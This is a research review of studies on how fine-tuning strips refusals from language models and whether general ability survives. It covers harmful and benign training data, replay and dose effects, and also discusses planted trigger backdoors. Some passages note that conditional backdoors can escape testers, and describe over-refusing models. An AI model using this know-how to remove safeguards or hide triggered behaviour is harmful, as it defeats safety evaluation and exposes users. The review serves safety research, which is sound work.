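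At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The probe's lowest AUROC was 0.9987. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 288 requests of each kind there are 82,944 possible pairs, and in the worst version the probe put only about 108 of them in the wrong order.

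The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins. There, the scores of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless requests, which did not change. In the versions with weakened refusals, the typical separation between the two groups was 38% of the original, compared with 87% in the versions that kept their refusals. Versions whose compliance had risen more retained less separation (rank correlation −0.87).

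The drift was also uneven. The requests that a model answered after training had drifted furthest, and most of them had not been borderline by the original model's scores. The earlier example, which tripled the odds of compliance for every request, is therefore too simple. Training on harmless data seems to raise those odds much more for some harmful requests than for others, and Cao and colleagues leave open why.

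These results make it unlikely that the models lost their refusals because they could no longer recognize harm. But a probe doesn't show whether a model uses the information it detects. The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the test set, whose harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from new sources, the probe was weaker even in the original models, and the versions with weakened refusals typically kept 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the request.

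*Safety at One Shot* (2026), whose tests include persona data, reports that a single example can repair a fine-tuned model's safety. This offers some indirect support for the view that fine-tuning suppresses a model's habit of refusing rather than erasing its knowledge of which requests are harmful, since one example could plausibly restore a habit but could hardly reteach that knowledge.

Recognizing a harmful request is different from knowing chemistry or doing algebra, and Cao and colleagues did not measure general ability. Their finding makes it more plausible that other knowledge also survives, but that would need separate testing.

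One of their side experiments suggests how much usefulness a model could lose through a change in behavior alone. They trained a reasoning model, which normally works through a problem before answering, on the same harmless datasets. Before this training, the model finished its reasoning on 249 of 288 harmful requests. After training on ordinary instruction data, it almost stopped reasoning, and finished its reasoning in at most 50 of 676 test answers in any run. Such a model might keep all its mathematical knowledge and still do badly on hard problems.

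### Which harmless data weakens refusals

Harmless datasets differ greatly in how much they weaken refusals. In the seven main models that Cao and colleagues tested, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 training runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics and medical exam questions had almost no effect, except that mathematics raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. The choice of examples within a dataset also matters. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), 100 selected Alpaca examples raised Llama 3 8B's harmful compliance to 57%, compared with 25.9% for randomly chosen ones.

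Distribution mismatch, which also seems to drive forgetting, may be part of the explanation. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly. Training the model on those answers weakened its refusals much less than training it on the datasets' original answers. This is close to the missing experiment that changes only who writes the answers, but the researchers measured safety and not general ability, so it doesn't show whether the self-written answers preserved both.

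Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, had another model rewrite harmless answers in a more structured format without changing their content. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe replies to 15.3% of harmful questions after training on the original answers in a medical dataset, and to 4.5% after training on the rewritten ones, about the same as before either training run. The rewritten answers were also more predictable, with a loss of 0.58 instead of 1.31. That fits the mismatch explanation but doesn't prove it, because structured text is easier for any model to predict.

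About 15% of the answers in one dataset mentioned that an AI had written them. When Li and colleagues removed these statements from a rewritten version of the dataset, unsafe replies rose from 3.1% to 39.3% in Llama 3 but only from 4.3% to 5.8% in Qwen2. Reminders of being an AI may have kept the refusals in place, the reverse of identity-shifting, but the edit may also have removed examples of declining, because many of those answers began by declining to give up-to-date information. Li and colleagues did not test general ability either.

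### Unstable safety scores

Results sometimes differ even for the same model and dataset. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K substantially reduced its safety. Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset three times, and each time it complied with 0.3% of harmful requests, slightly less than before training. Different training settings or safety tests could explain the difference.

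Chance also has a large effect. Fraser and colleagues tested individual models five times each without changing them, and the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The same fine-tuned model could answer a request with a reprimand on one occasion and fulfill it on another. Making word choice more random increased average harmfulness for Llama but had no clear effect on Mistral.

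Fine-tuning services add safeguards that outsiders can't see. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on harmless data through OpenAI's service in 2025, the model became safer on average, and the service logged a safety check before releasing it to the customer. The 2023 results for GPT-3.5 Turbo may therefore be a poor guide to how the same data would affect a model trained through the service now.

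This instability also affects comparisons of retained helpfulness. Researchers comparing how much ability two datasets preserve should use models that have lost about the same share of their refusals, but a single run does not measure that share reliably. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B three times on each of two datasets, changing only the random seed. The model complied with 59%, 34% and 47% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca, and with 58%, 34% and 44% after Dolly. The averages are less than two points apart, but a researcher who ran each dataset once could have found a gap of more than 20 points in either direction. *GradShield* (2026) still uses identity-shifting data to test a defense, but repeats those runs with five seeds.

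## Experiments that mix in ordinary instruction data

Training on ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals by itself, so mixing this data with harmful question-answer pairs won't necessarily keep the model safe. The added data may still help the model keep its general ability. If so, tests that train only on harmful pairs overstate how much ability a model would lose when someone removes its refusals in order to misuse it.

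Most published experiments with mixtures come from research on fine-tuning services, where the concern is hidden harmful data. These experiments closely measure how often the model gives harmful answers, but they usually measure its usefulness only on the customer's own task.

### Three effects of ordinary data

Ordinary data gives the model practice in skills it already has, which is the purpose of the replay term in the loss. It also makes the harmful examples a smaller part of each training step. Ordinary data can also remove refusals on its own. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on Alpaca alone typically raised compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points.

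If a share s of the examples is harmful, the average training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \left[ s\, g_{\text{harm}} + (1 - s)\, g_{\text{ord}} \right]$$

where g_harm and g_ord are the average gradients on the harmful and ordinary examples, and η is the learning rate. Dilution is the factor s in front of g_harm. The other two effects both come from g_ord, which can help preserve mathematics while making refusals less likely.

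Diluting harmful examples with ordinary data weakens the average training step's effect on refusal, but not necessarily the effect of the whole run. Suppose a step on harmful examples lowers some measure of refusal by 10 units, and a step on ordinary examples lowers it by 1. If a tenth of the data is harmful, a pass through the mixture includes nine ordinary steps for every harmful one. Those ten steps lower refusal by 19 units, an average of 1.9 each, while the harmful step alone would lower it by 10. If the ordinary data had no effect on refusal, both totals would be 10. Real training steps don't all have the same effect, but the example shows why the number of harmful examples may matter more than their share.

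*GradShield* estimates how training on each example would affect a model's refusals by taking the dot product of the example's gradient with the gradient of a safety score. It then discards the examples most likely to weaken refusals, including some that look harmless.

### Harmful pairs added to task data

In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2025), Yang, Tao and colleagues trained each of five chat models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, on five task datasets. They then repeated the training after adding 100, 500 or 1,500 harmful pairs from BeaverTails, a public collection. They tested refusals with 700 harmful questions. The table averages the results over the five models, and its last column compares each model with a version trained only on the task data.

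| Task | Task examples | Harmful share with 1,500 pairs | Harmful answers with 100 pairs | Harmful answers with 1,500 pairs | Change in task score with 1,500 pairs, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 77,577 | 1.9% | 30.0% | 57.3% | +0.9 |
| Detecting AI-written abstracts | 29,790 | 4.8% | 25.6% | 56.2% | +1.0 |
| Shell commands | 26,797 | 5.3% | 27.6% | 59.3% | +0.2 |
| Dialogue summaries | 14,732 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 53.6% | +0.1 |
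| Detecting toxic prompts | 5,082 | 22.8% | 22.8% | 57.5% | −15.8 |

With 1,500 harmful pairs, the models gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. (The paper's text says all of them, but its results show 40.6% for Llama-2-7B trained on dialogue summaries.)

There is little sign that the ordinary data diluted the effect of the harmful data. The harmful share of the smallest dataset was twelve times that of the largest, yet the rates of harmful answers were almost the same. With only 100 pairs, the largest dataset had the highest average rate. The type of task data seems to have mattered more than the amount, since dialogue summaries preserved more refusals than any other task. The choice of model mattered even more. With 100 pairs, the two Llama models gave harmful answers to at most 6% of the questions, while the other three ranged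 from 10% to 51%.

Task scores hardly changed on the four larger datasets, but they fell for every model on the smallest, by 5.6 to 32.6 points. Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute this drop to the small number of task examples. It could also come from a conflict between the two kinds of data, because the task teaches a model to label toxic prompts while the harmful pairs teach it to answer them. Repeating the experiment with 5,000 database queries would help separate these explanations.

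Steady task scores do not show that the models kept their general ability. All five scored 0% on database queries before training and about 80% afterwards, so the test measured a skill they had just learned. The models might have forgotten much of their history or arithmetic without lowering that score. They also practised only one narrow skill on the task data, and training on narrow data can itself cause forgetting. The experiment shows that a model can learn a new task and lose its refusals at the same time, which is important for fine-tuning services, but it provides little evidence about whether the model kept its earlier abilities.

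### Changing the harmful share

Many studies of defenses hold the total number of examples fixed and replace some ordinary examples with harmful ones. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, most of them GSM8K problems. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) used a similar design with Llama 3 8B, and *Safety Anchor* (2026) varied the harmful share for Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives their results for fine-tuning without a defense, at the lowest and highest harmful-data shares each study tested.

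| Study | Harmful share | Harmful answers | Accuracy on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Le and colleagues | 0% → 25% | 2.1% → 27.9% | 12.2% → 10.5% |
| *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* | 0% → 50% | 2.2% → 71.3% | 41.1% → 37.1% |
| *Safety Anchor* | 5% → 30% | 66.5% → 70.5% | 95.6% → 95.2% |

A larger harmful share removed more refusals and reduced accuracy on the task only slightly. But in this design, the amount of ordinary data shrinks as the amount of harmful data grows. At a 25% harmful share, Llama 2 trained on 750 mathematics problems instead of 1,000, and that reduction alone might explain its loss of 1.7 points. The loss may also be partly noise, because the standard error of a 12% score on a test of 1,000 problems is about one point.

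The levels of harmful answers aren't comparable across the studies. Qwen2.5-7B had lost most of its refusals at a 5% share, while Llama 2 kept most of them at 25%, but the models, tasks and prior safety training all differed. The researchers in the Llama 2 experiment had done the refusal training themselves.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues also kept the harmful share at 20% and varied the total number of examples. Training on more examples made the model better at mathematics and less safe. Since the numbers of harmful and ordinary examples grew together, this comparison can't show how much each contributed to the loss of refusals.

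*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compared several defenses on Qwen-3.5-4B, with harmful examples making up 5% to 50% of the training data. On GSM8K, the two defenses that kept harmful answers lowest did so only by preventing the model from learning the task, which left its accuracy near 15%. In safety removal, conversely, a mixture might appear to preserve a model's abilities when it has merely changed the model too little to remove many refusals.

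### Adding ordinary data to a fixed number of harmful examples

A more direct test of dilution holds the number of harmful examples fixed and adds ordinary ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) while planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests followed by the trigger and to refuse harmful requests without it. The training data contained equal numbers of both kinds of example, plus varying amounts of ordinary instruction data.

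The number of triggered examples largely determined how often the backdoor worked, and adding ordinary data made very little difference. Each result was the median of five runs. The earlier arithmetic predicts this pattern if the ordinary data has little effect on the behavior and the model sees every example once.

In a related experiment on pretraining, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model needed more triggered examples in total to learn the behavior when each training step contained more of them. They suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive steps on such examples, however many each step contains. If so, mixing in ordinary data could make a fixed set of harmful examples more effective by spreading them over more steps.

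These results apply only partly to safety removal. The mixture included refusals of requests without the trigger, so it was designed to preserve refusals most of the time. The main measures cover whether the backdoor works and stays hidden, so they can't show whether ordinary data preserves a model's mathematical ability or knowledge.

### Clean data can make a hidden behavior conditional

Clean data can strengthen what a model learns from the bad examples. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported that some poisoned data had little effect alone but created a backdoor once mixed with clean, contrasting data.

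In the main experiment, researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A second copy, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

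Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German, so the additional training steps don't explain this result.

The effect also occurred with harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of gaming the criteria used to grade a task, under a system prompt that asked for this behavior. They measured broader misconduct in answers to unrelated questions. Training on these examples alone raised the share of misaligned answers under that prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. When four fifths of the data consisted of the original model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the share reached 15.7% under the gaming prompt and 4.5% under the normal one. All of these runs had the same number of steps.

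Unrelated data had a weaker effect. The rate under the special prompt was 9.7% when Alpaca replaced the model's own answers and 6.0% when GSM8K did. In the experiment with German, replacing all the clean lists with Alpaca eliminated the effect.

Their explanation is that the poisoned data alone doesn't reveal whether the trait belongs to the task or to the trigger, because the two always occur together. Training then tends to link the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as

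$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger but not the task. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, and 0.03 with 100,000 unrelated ones.

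Unlike most of this poisoned data, harmful question-answer pairs have a strong effect by themselves. The closest parallel is an experiment in which training on risky financial advice alone made a model misaligned on every prompt. When Clarke and colleagues added a trigger to the advice and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger.

Something similar could happen in safety removal. If all the harmful examples share a system prompt or format that the ordinary examples lack, the model might comply only when that feature is present. A tester who left it out would wrongly conclude that the model still refuses harmful requests. Similarly, if the harmful examples have careless answers and the ordinary examples have good ones, the model could learn to be careless only with harmful requests, and tests of general ability would miss the damage. These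 are extrapolations, since Clarke and colleagues measured neither general ability nor the quality of answers to formerly refused requests, and their language-model experiments used only two small models.

### Training models to refuse

Experiments that add safety training, rather than remove it, provide better evidence on general ability. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (October 2025), Mou, Zhou and colleagues trained three chat models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts. They compared full fine-tuning on this safety data alone, full fine-tuning with 12,000 general instruction examples added, and LoRA on the safety data alone. The table shows scores in percent, and a lower jailbreak rate means a safer model.

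| Model and test | Before | Full fine-tuning, safety data only | Full fine-tuning, general data added | LoRA, safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 54.5 | 9.3 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 45.8 | 32.6 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks | 18.3 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 56.8 | 6.3 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 10.0 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.6 |
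| Mistral 7B, successful jailbreaks | 56.7 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 70.4 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 71.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, successful jailbreaks | 40.1 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 7.8 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone severely damaged Llama and Mistral, and replay with general data repaired most of the damage. The damaged models scored 9.3% and 6.3% on MMLU, far below the level of guessing, so they can't simply have forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues read the replies and found that these models often refused harmless requests. Much of the apparent benefit of general data may therefore come from teaching the models to answer ordinary questions again. Safety removal trains a model to comply, so it shouldn't cause these refusals.

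Qwen's mathematics score is more informative. The model's MMLU score fell only slightly, which suggests that it was still answering most questions, but its mathematics score fell by 10.8 points. Adding 12,000 general examples recovered only one of those points. The examples came from OpenOrca, which contains answers generated by other models, so distribution mismatch might explain why they helped so little. Mou and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

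LoRA preserved general ability without any general data, except for a moderate drop in Mistral's MMLU score. Switching to LoRA preserved Qwen's mathematical ability far better than adding general data did. The study didn't test LoRA combined with general data, so it doesn't show whether the data would have helped further.

General data also made refusal training less effective. This result is the least likely to carry over to safety removal, because ordinary examples teach compliance, which works against refusal training but helps safety removal. A developer adding refusals may therefore have to balance safety against general ability, while someone removing refusals might not face that trade-off.

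*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the refusal data the same and adding an equal number of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. With the added data, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 30–51% of harmless requests of this kind, down from 74–84%. The jailbreak success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with one selection of refusal data and from 3.1% to 7.9% with another. As in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, contrasting examples helped the model learn when the new behavior should apply. However, the added examples also doubled the amount of training data, and refusals of harmless requests are only one part of retained helpfulness.

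### Replaying a model's own refusals

Developers can also use replay to preserve a model's refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. This is difficult for outsiders because few developers publish their safety data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (March 2026) tried generative replay, in which the model writes the data itself. They had four chat models write and answer safety-related requests, then made this material a tenth of the data for training the models on mathematics, common sense and medical questions.

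The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers after training. The last column covers the runs that used BeaverTails as the safety data instead. BeaverTails is also the source of the harmful pairs in the study by Yang, Tao and colleagues.

| Model | No safety data | Self-written safety data | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 14.01 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 0.58 | 31.60 |
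| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 10.70 | 42.21 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 13.68 | 43.42 |

Self-written data preserved refusals in all four models, while BeaverTails made three of them much less safe. Fang and colleagues blame the drop on low-quality or noisy examples in BeaverTails, a public dataset. For OLMo 2, the only one of the four with published training data, self-written examples worked about as well as the original safety data.

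For Llama 3, however, most of the improvement came from replacing the model's unsafe answers with safe ones rather than from replay itself. Training on the model's unedited answers lowered harmful responses only from 6.28% to 5.91%, because some of those answers were unsafe. Discarding the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, and replacing them lowered it to 0.58%. The edited data taught the model to refuse requests it had previously answered. Results for OLMo 2 are better evidence for replay, since unedited answers reduced its harmful responses from 0.95% to 0.55%.

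Replay reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the trained tasks. Mistral was an exception, losing 9.3 points on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to and 4.2 on medical questions. Harmful answers often increased again at the largest replay shares that Fang and colleagues tested, so more replay wasn't always safer.

The principle should carry over to safety removal, where someone could replay a model's own answers to ordinary questions to protect its general ability. The amounts probably don't carry over, because refusing is a fairly uniform behavior that a few examples can restore, while general ability includes many skills that a small sample may not cover. The accuracy scores in this study also come from the tasks the models were training on, so they don't measure how well replay protects other abilities. The replay experiments by Shi, Kou and Zhou are closer to that question,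 but their models were learning new facts, not how to comply with harmful requests.

### A controlled test of replay

Researchers would need to hold the harmful data and the number of training steps fixed to isolate the protective effect of ordinary data. The main designs each change something besides the ordinary data.

| Comparison | Harmful examples | Ordinary examples | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
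| Add harmful pairs to task data | Increase | Fixed | Increase |
| Raise the harmful share of a fixed total | Increase | Decrease | Fixed |
| Enlarge the dataset at a fixed harmful share | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| Add ordinary data to fixed harmful data | Fixed | Increase | Increase |
| Controlled test of replay | Fixed | None or some | Fixed |

A controlled test would train two copies of a model on the same harmful examples at every step. One copy would also train on ordinary examples, through a separate loss term that left the weight on the harmful examples unchanged. Any difference in general ability between the two would come from the ordinary data. A third copy, trained only on the ordinary examples, would show how much those examples weaken refusals by themselves. A fourth, trained on the harmful examples with a reduced weight, would show the effect of dilution.

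The tests would have to include skills that the ordinary data doesn't cover, because otherwise a narrow dataset could look protective just by training the tested skill. They should also check whether answers to formerly refused questions are correct. Researchers could do this without dangerous material by following the design of Nikolić and colleagues.

No published study appears to have run this comparison. *RefusalGuard* comes close to half of it by training models on ten harmful examples without ordinary data, then testing mathematics and other skills. But its main table of those results omits the scores from before training, so it doesn't show how much ability the models lost. Clarke and colleagues matched the number of training steps with and without clean data, but measured how strongly the model learned a hidden behavior, not how much of its earlier ability it kept.

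## Experiments that vary the number of examples and the length of training

The amount of training affects both how often a model refuses and how much ability it retains. If refusals disappear after a little training and ability declines only after more, someone could remove the refusals and stop before doing much damage. If the two decline together, removing refusals always reduces ability. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both after several different amounts of training, but most studies have measured only refusals.

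### Examples, passes and updates

Papers usually describe the dose by the number of distinct examples, but a model may go through the same examples many times. Researchers call each full pass an epoch. Within a pass, the model processes the examples in batches and changes its weights once per batch. With N distinct examples, E passes and B examples in a full batch,

$$\text{examples seen} = N \times E, \qquad \text{updates} = E \times \lceil N / B \rceil$$

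where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful pairs. Yang's group made 25 passes through the data and Qi's made five, for totals of 2,500 and 500 examples, counting repeats. Yang's group fit all 100 pairs into each batch, so it made one update per pass, or 25 in total. Qi's group used smaller batches and made 50 updates, each with a larger step size. Yang's model was therefore trained on five times as many examples as Qi's but updated half as many times. These figures are uncertain because, according to the appendix to Yang's paper, *Shadow Alignment*, the training loss took 100 to 200 steps to level off, which doesn't fit with 25 updates.

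Training on more examples usually means more weight updates. Qi's group made five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful pairs, updating Llama's weights 5, 25 or 50 times. Any difference between those runs could come from the greater variety of examples or from the additional training. Yang's group states the number of passes only for runs with 100 pairs. If they kept that number the same, their run with 2,000 pairs had 16 times as many updates as their run with 100.

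### How quickly refusals disappear

The main series date from 2023. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered. Yang's group counted any answer that broke the rules, while Qi's counted only replies that GPT-4 gave the top harmfulness score.

| Study and model | What varied | Doses | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-2-13B-Chat | Harmful pairs | 0, 50, 100, 500, 2,000 | 0%, 93%, 99.5%, 100%, 100% |
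| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful pairs | 0, 10, 50, 100 | 1.8%, 88.8%, 87.0%, 91.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful pairs | 0, 10, 50, 100 | 0.3%, 50.0%, 80.3%, 80.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Passes over ten identity-shifting examples | 0, 3, 5, 10 | 0%, 7.3%, 49.1%, 87.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Passes over ten identity-shifting examples | 0, 3, 5, 10 | 0%, 54.2%, 72.1%, 68.2% |

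Most of the change from training on harmful pairs had occurred by the smallest number of pairs tested. Yang's group tested 200 questions, so the rise from 99.5% to 100% is a difference of one question. In Qi's Llama results, the difference between training on 50 pairs and 100 pairs is one reply out of 330.

Zhan and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4. Training on a tenth of their 340 pairs, or about 30 examples, was enough to make it answer nearly all of their 59 test requests. With so few examples, more of the answers were only "partially harmful", which means that the model answered but also discouraged the user from going ahead. These answers may have been just as accurate as the others.

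Training on a few harmful examples still weakens refusals in newer models. In *RefusalGuard*, five models from 2024 with 2 to 14 billion parameters complied with 68% to 79% of harmful requests on three benchmarks after LoRA training on ten harmful examples.

The number of passes can matter as much as the number of examples. After three passes over the ten identity-shifting examples, GPT-3.5 gave answers with the highest harmfulness score to 7.3% of requests. After ten passes, it did so for 87.3%. A report that ten examples did or didn't remove a model's refusals therefore means little unless it gives the number of passes. With the 100 harmful pairs, however, Qi and colleagues found that the number of passes made little difference, presumably because the model had already stopped refusing most requests.

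Refusals can also decline gradually. *RefusalGuard* also tested Llama 3.1 8B throughout a long training run with a different method, which learns small edits to the model's internal activations. The success rate of harmful requests rose steadily from 7% to 41% and was still rising at the last checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training).

### The ability scores from 2023

Only Yang and colleagues tried to measure helpfulness at several doses. Their six-benchmark comparison covered just the 100-example models, so for the other doses they used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Scores fell as the number of training examples grew. (The paper's text describes this chart as varying the number of epochs, but the chart itself is labelled by data size.)

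TruthfulQA is a poor substitute for a test of general ability. The training answers included health, legal and financial advice from an older model, and some of it was presumably wrong. A model trained on these answers could learn to favor dubious claims while keeping its mathematical ability and most of its knowledge. The decline might also come from the additional updates rather than the additional examples.

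In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of examples at 100 and varied how many categories of harm they covered.

| Categories of harm | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, 0 to 1 | 0.0138 | 0.0142 | 0.0148 | 0.0153 |
| Preference score | 0.9766 | 0.9746 | 0.9660 | 0.9613 |

The preference score is the reward model's estimate of human judgment. It fell from 0.9766 to 0.9613 with more varied data, a tiny drop of about 1.6%. The replies were to harmful questions, so the score doesn't measure helpfulness on ordinary tasks, and it reflects more than answer quality. People tend to dislike harmful replies, and the researchers also used this reward model as an indicator of harmfulness. The score may therefore have fallen because the answers became more harmful, even if they were no less competent.

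The 2023 experiments show fairly well how refusals change with the amount of training, but they show almost nothing about how ability changes. Qi and colleagues measured MT-Bench scores after only one amount of training on each kind of data, and Zhan and colleagues ran their benchmarks only on models trained with all 340 pairs.

### Why refusals could level off first

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Compliance can't exceed 100%, and once a model is likely to comply with a request, making it more likely barely changes the count. Suppose that a model's probability of complying after t updates is

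$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.5t - 5)}}$$

and that each update also costs it 0.2 points on a mathematics test.

| Updates | Compliance | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 80 |
| 10 | 50% | 78 |
| 20 | 99.3% | 76 |
| 40 | 100% | 72 |

The first 20 updates remove nearly all the refusals and lower the mathematics score by four points. The next 20 lower the score by another four points but remove almost no more refusals. Real requests differ in how firmly the model refuses them, so the curve of refusals removed would rise less steeply, but it would still flatten at the top.

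Tokens that the model already predicts well have little effect on further weight updates, and the model soon learns to predict the compliant opening of an answer. Once refusals have gone, training therefore mostly teaches the model the content and style of the answers, which seems to be what damages other abilities.

Repeating examples should affect the model differently from adding new ones. When a model sees the same 100 answers many times, it eventually memorizes them and the training updates get smaller for every token, whereas new examples keep supplying unfamiliar text. Twenty passes over 100 examples should therefore carry more risk of memorization than one pass over 2,000, but less risk of sustained drift towards the author's style, even though the model sees 2,000 examples either way. None of the 2023 series can test this, since none compared more examples with more passes at the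 same number of updates.

### Overfitting and the quality of harmful answers

Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over Alpaca did not necessarily raise the share of replies given the top harmfulness score. They thought the likely reason was overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on anything else. They suggested that overfitting could lower the quality of harmful answers as well as ordinary ones.

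This is plausible, because a memorizing model may repeat fragments of its training answers or miss the point of a question. If so, the curve for harmful answers could rise and then fall, and a model could become less dangerous without refusing more often. But Alpaca contains ordinary instructions, so the suggestion doesn't directly concern training on harmful pairs, where the number of passes made little difference.

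The identity-shifting results offer weak support at best. Llama's rate fell from 72.1% after five passes to 68.2% after ten, a drop of about 13 replies. A second training run might not reproduce that drop, and GPT-3.5's rate rose sharply over the same range.

A simpler possible explanation is that extra passes over ordinary data stop weakening the model's refusals, because the data contains no harmful requests. A top-score rate can't distinguish a model that still refuses from one that tries to help and does it badly. To tell them apart, researchers would have to count refusals and grade the remaining answers at each amount of training. If overfitting were the cause, refusals would stay rare while the answers became less accurate. Harmless questions with known answers, as in the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, would make this test possible.

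Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages, for one pass or three. They focus on the one-pass models because safety changed most in those, so more training did not mean a larger effect. After training, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, generally complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, which suggests that it had become worse at answering anything. The results on harmful requests alone could therefore be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

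Lost ability is a weaker explanation for the other models. Hawkins and colleagues also gave every model a shortened version of MMLU. In Gemma 3 1B, compliance with harmful requests tended to rise with the MMLU score, while in Llama 3.2 1B it rose as the score fell. Because the relationship wasn't consistent, a drop in harmful answers isn't enough to show that a model has overfit.

### Newer series that also measure ability

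Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla report the clearest recent series in *SafeTuneBed* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven ordinary datasets, varying only the share of harmful pairs mixed in (0%, 5% or 30%). With no defense, the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a stock refusal phrase rose from 13% to over 62%, though it reached only 38.5% with Alpaca. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 46%, and MT-Bench scores at about 6.8 to 7.0.

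In these experiments, refusal rates changed greatly while ability scores stayed nearly flat. The MT-Bench result is the more useful of the two because it covers written answers. But all of these models had been fine-tuned, so the comparison shows only that harmful pairs did little damage beyond whatever the ordinary data had done. The ordinary data made up at least 70% of the total and may have protected the models' abilities, as replay does.

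The same percentage can also mean very different amounts of training on harmful data. The datasets ranged from 1,000 examples to about 50,000, so 30% could mean roughly 300 harmful pairs or 15,000. The number of passes over the data ranged from one to 50.

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* instead kept the share of harmful data fixed and increased the total amount. These are its results for ordinary fine-tuning.

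| Training examples | Harmful answers | Accuracy on the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 39.9% |
| 1,500 | 38.7% | 43.5% |
| 2,000 | 55.7% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 | 63.2% | 46.4% |

Harmful answers increased at every step, though by less each time. Accuracy also rose, but it was measured on the task that the additional data taught, so the model could have been losing other abilities.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring both curves in *A Few Steps Further*. They trained each of four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 9,000 harmful pairs for three passes, recording harmfulness and general ability at 21 checkpoints. They did this at three learning rates, for the ordinary models and for versions hardened with six defenses.

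All 72 runs on hardened models made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1. In several runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. These runs are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because two of the six defenses aim to destroy a model's usefulness if someone trains it on harmful data. A StrongREJECT average also combines willingness to answer with answer quality, so it may level off because the model has stopped becoming more compliant or because its answers have started to get worse.

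Put side by side, the studies rarely measure the same two things.

| Study | What varied | Measure of lost refusals | Measure of ability at each dose |
|---|---|---|---|
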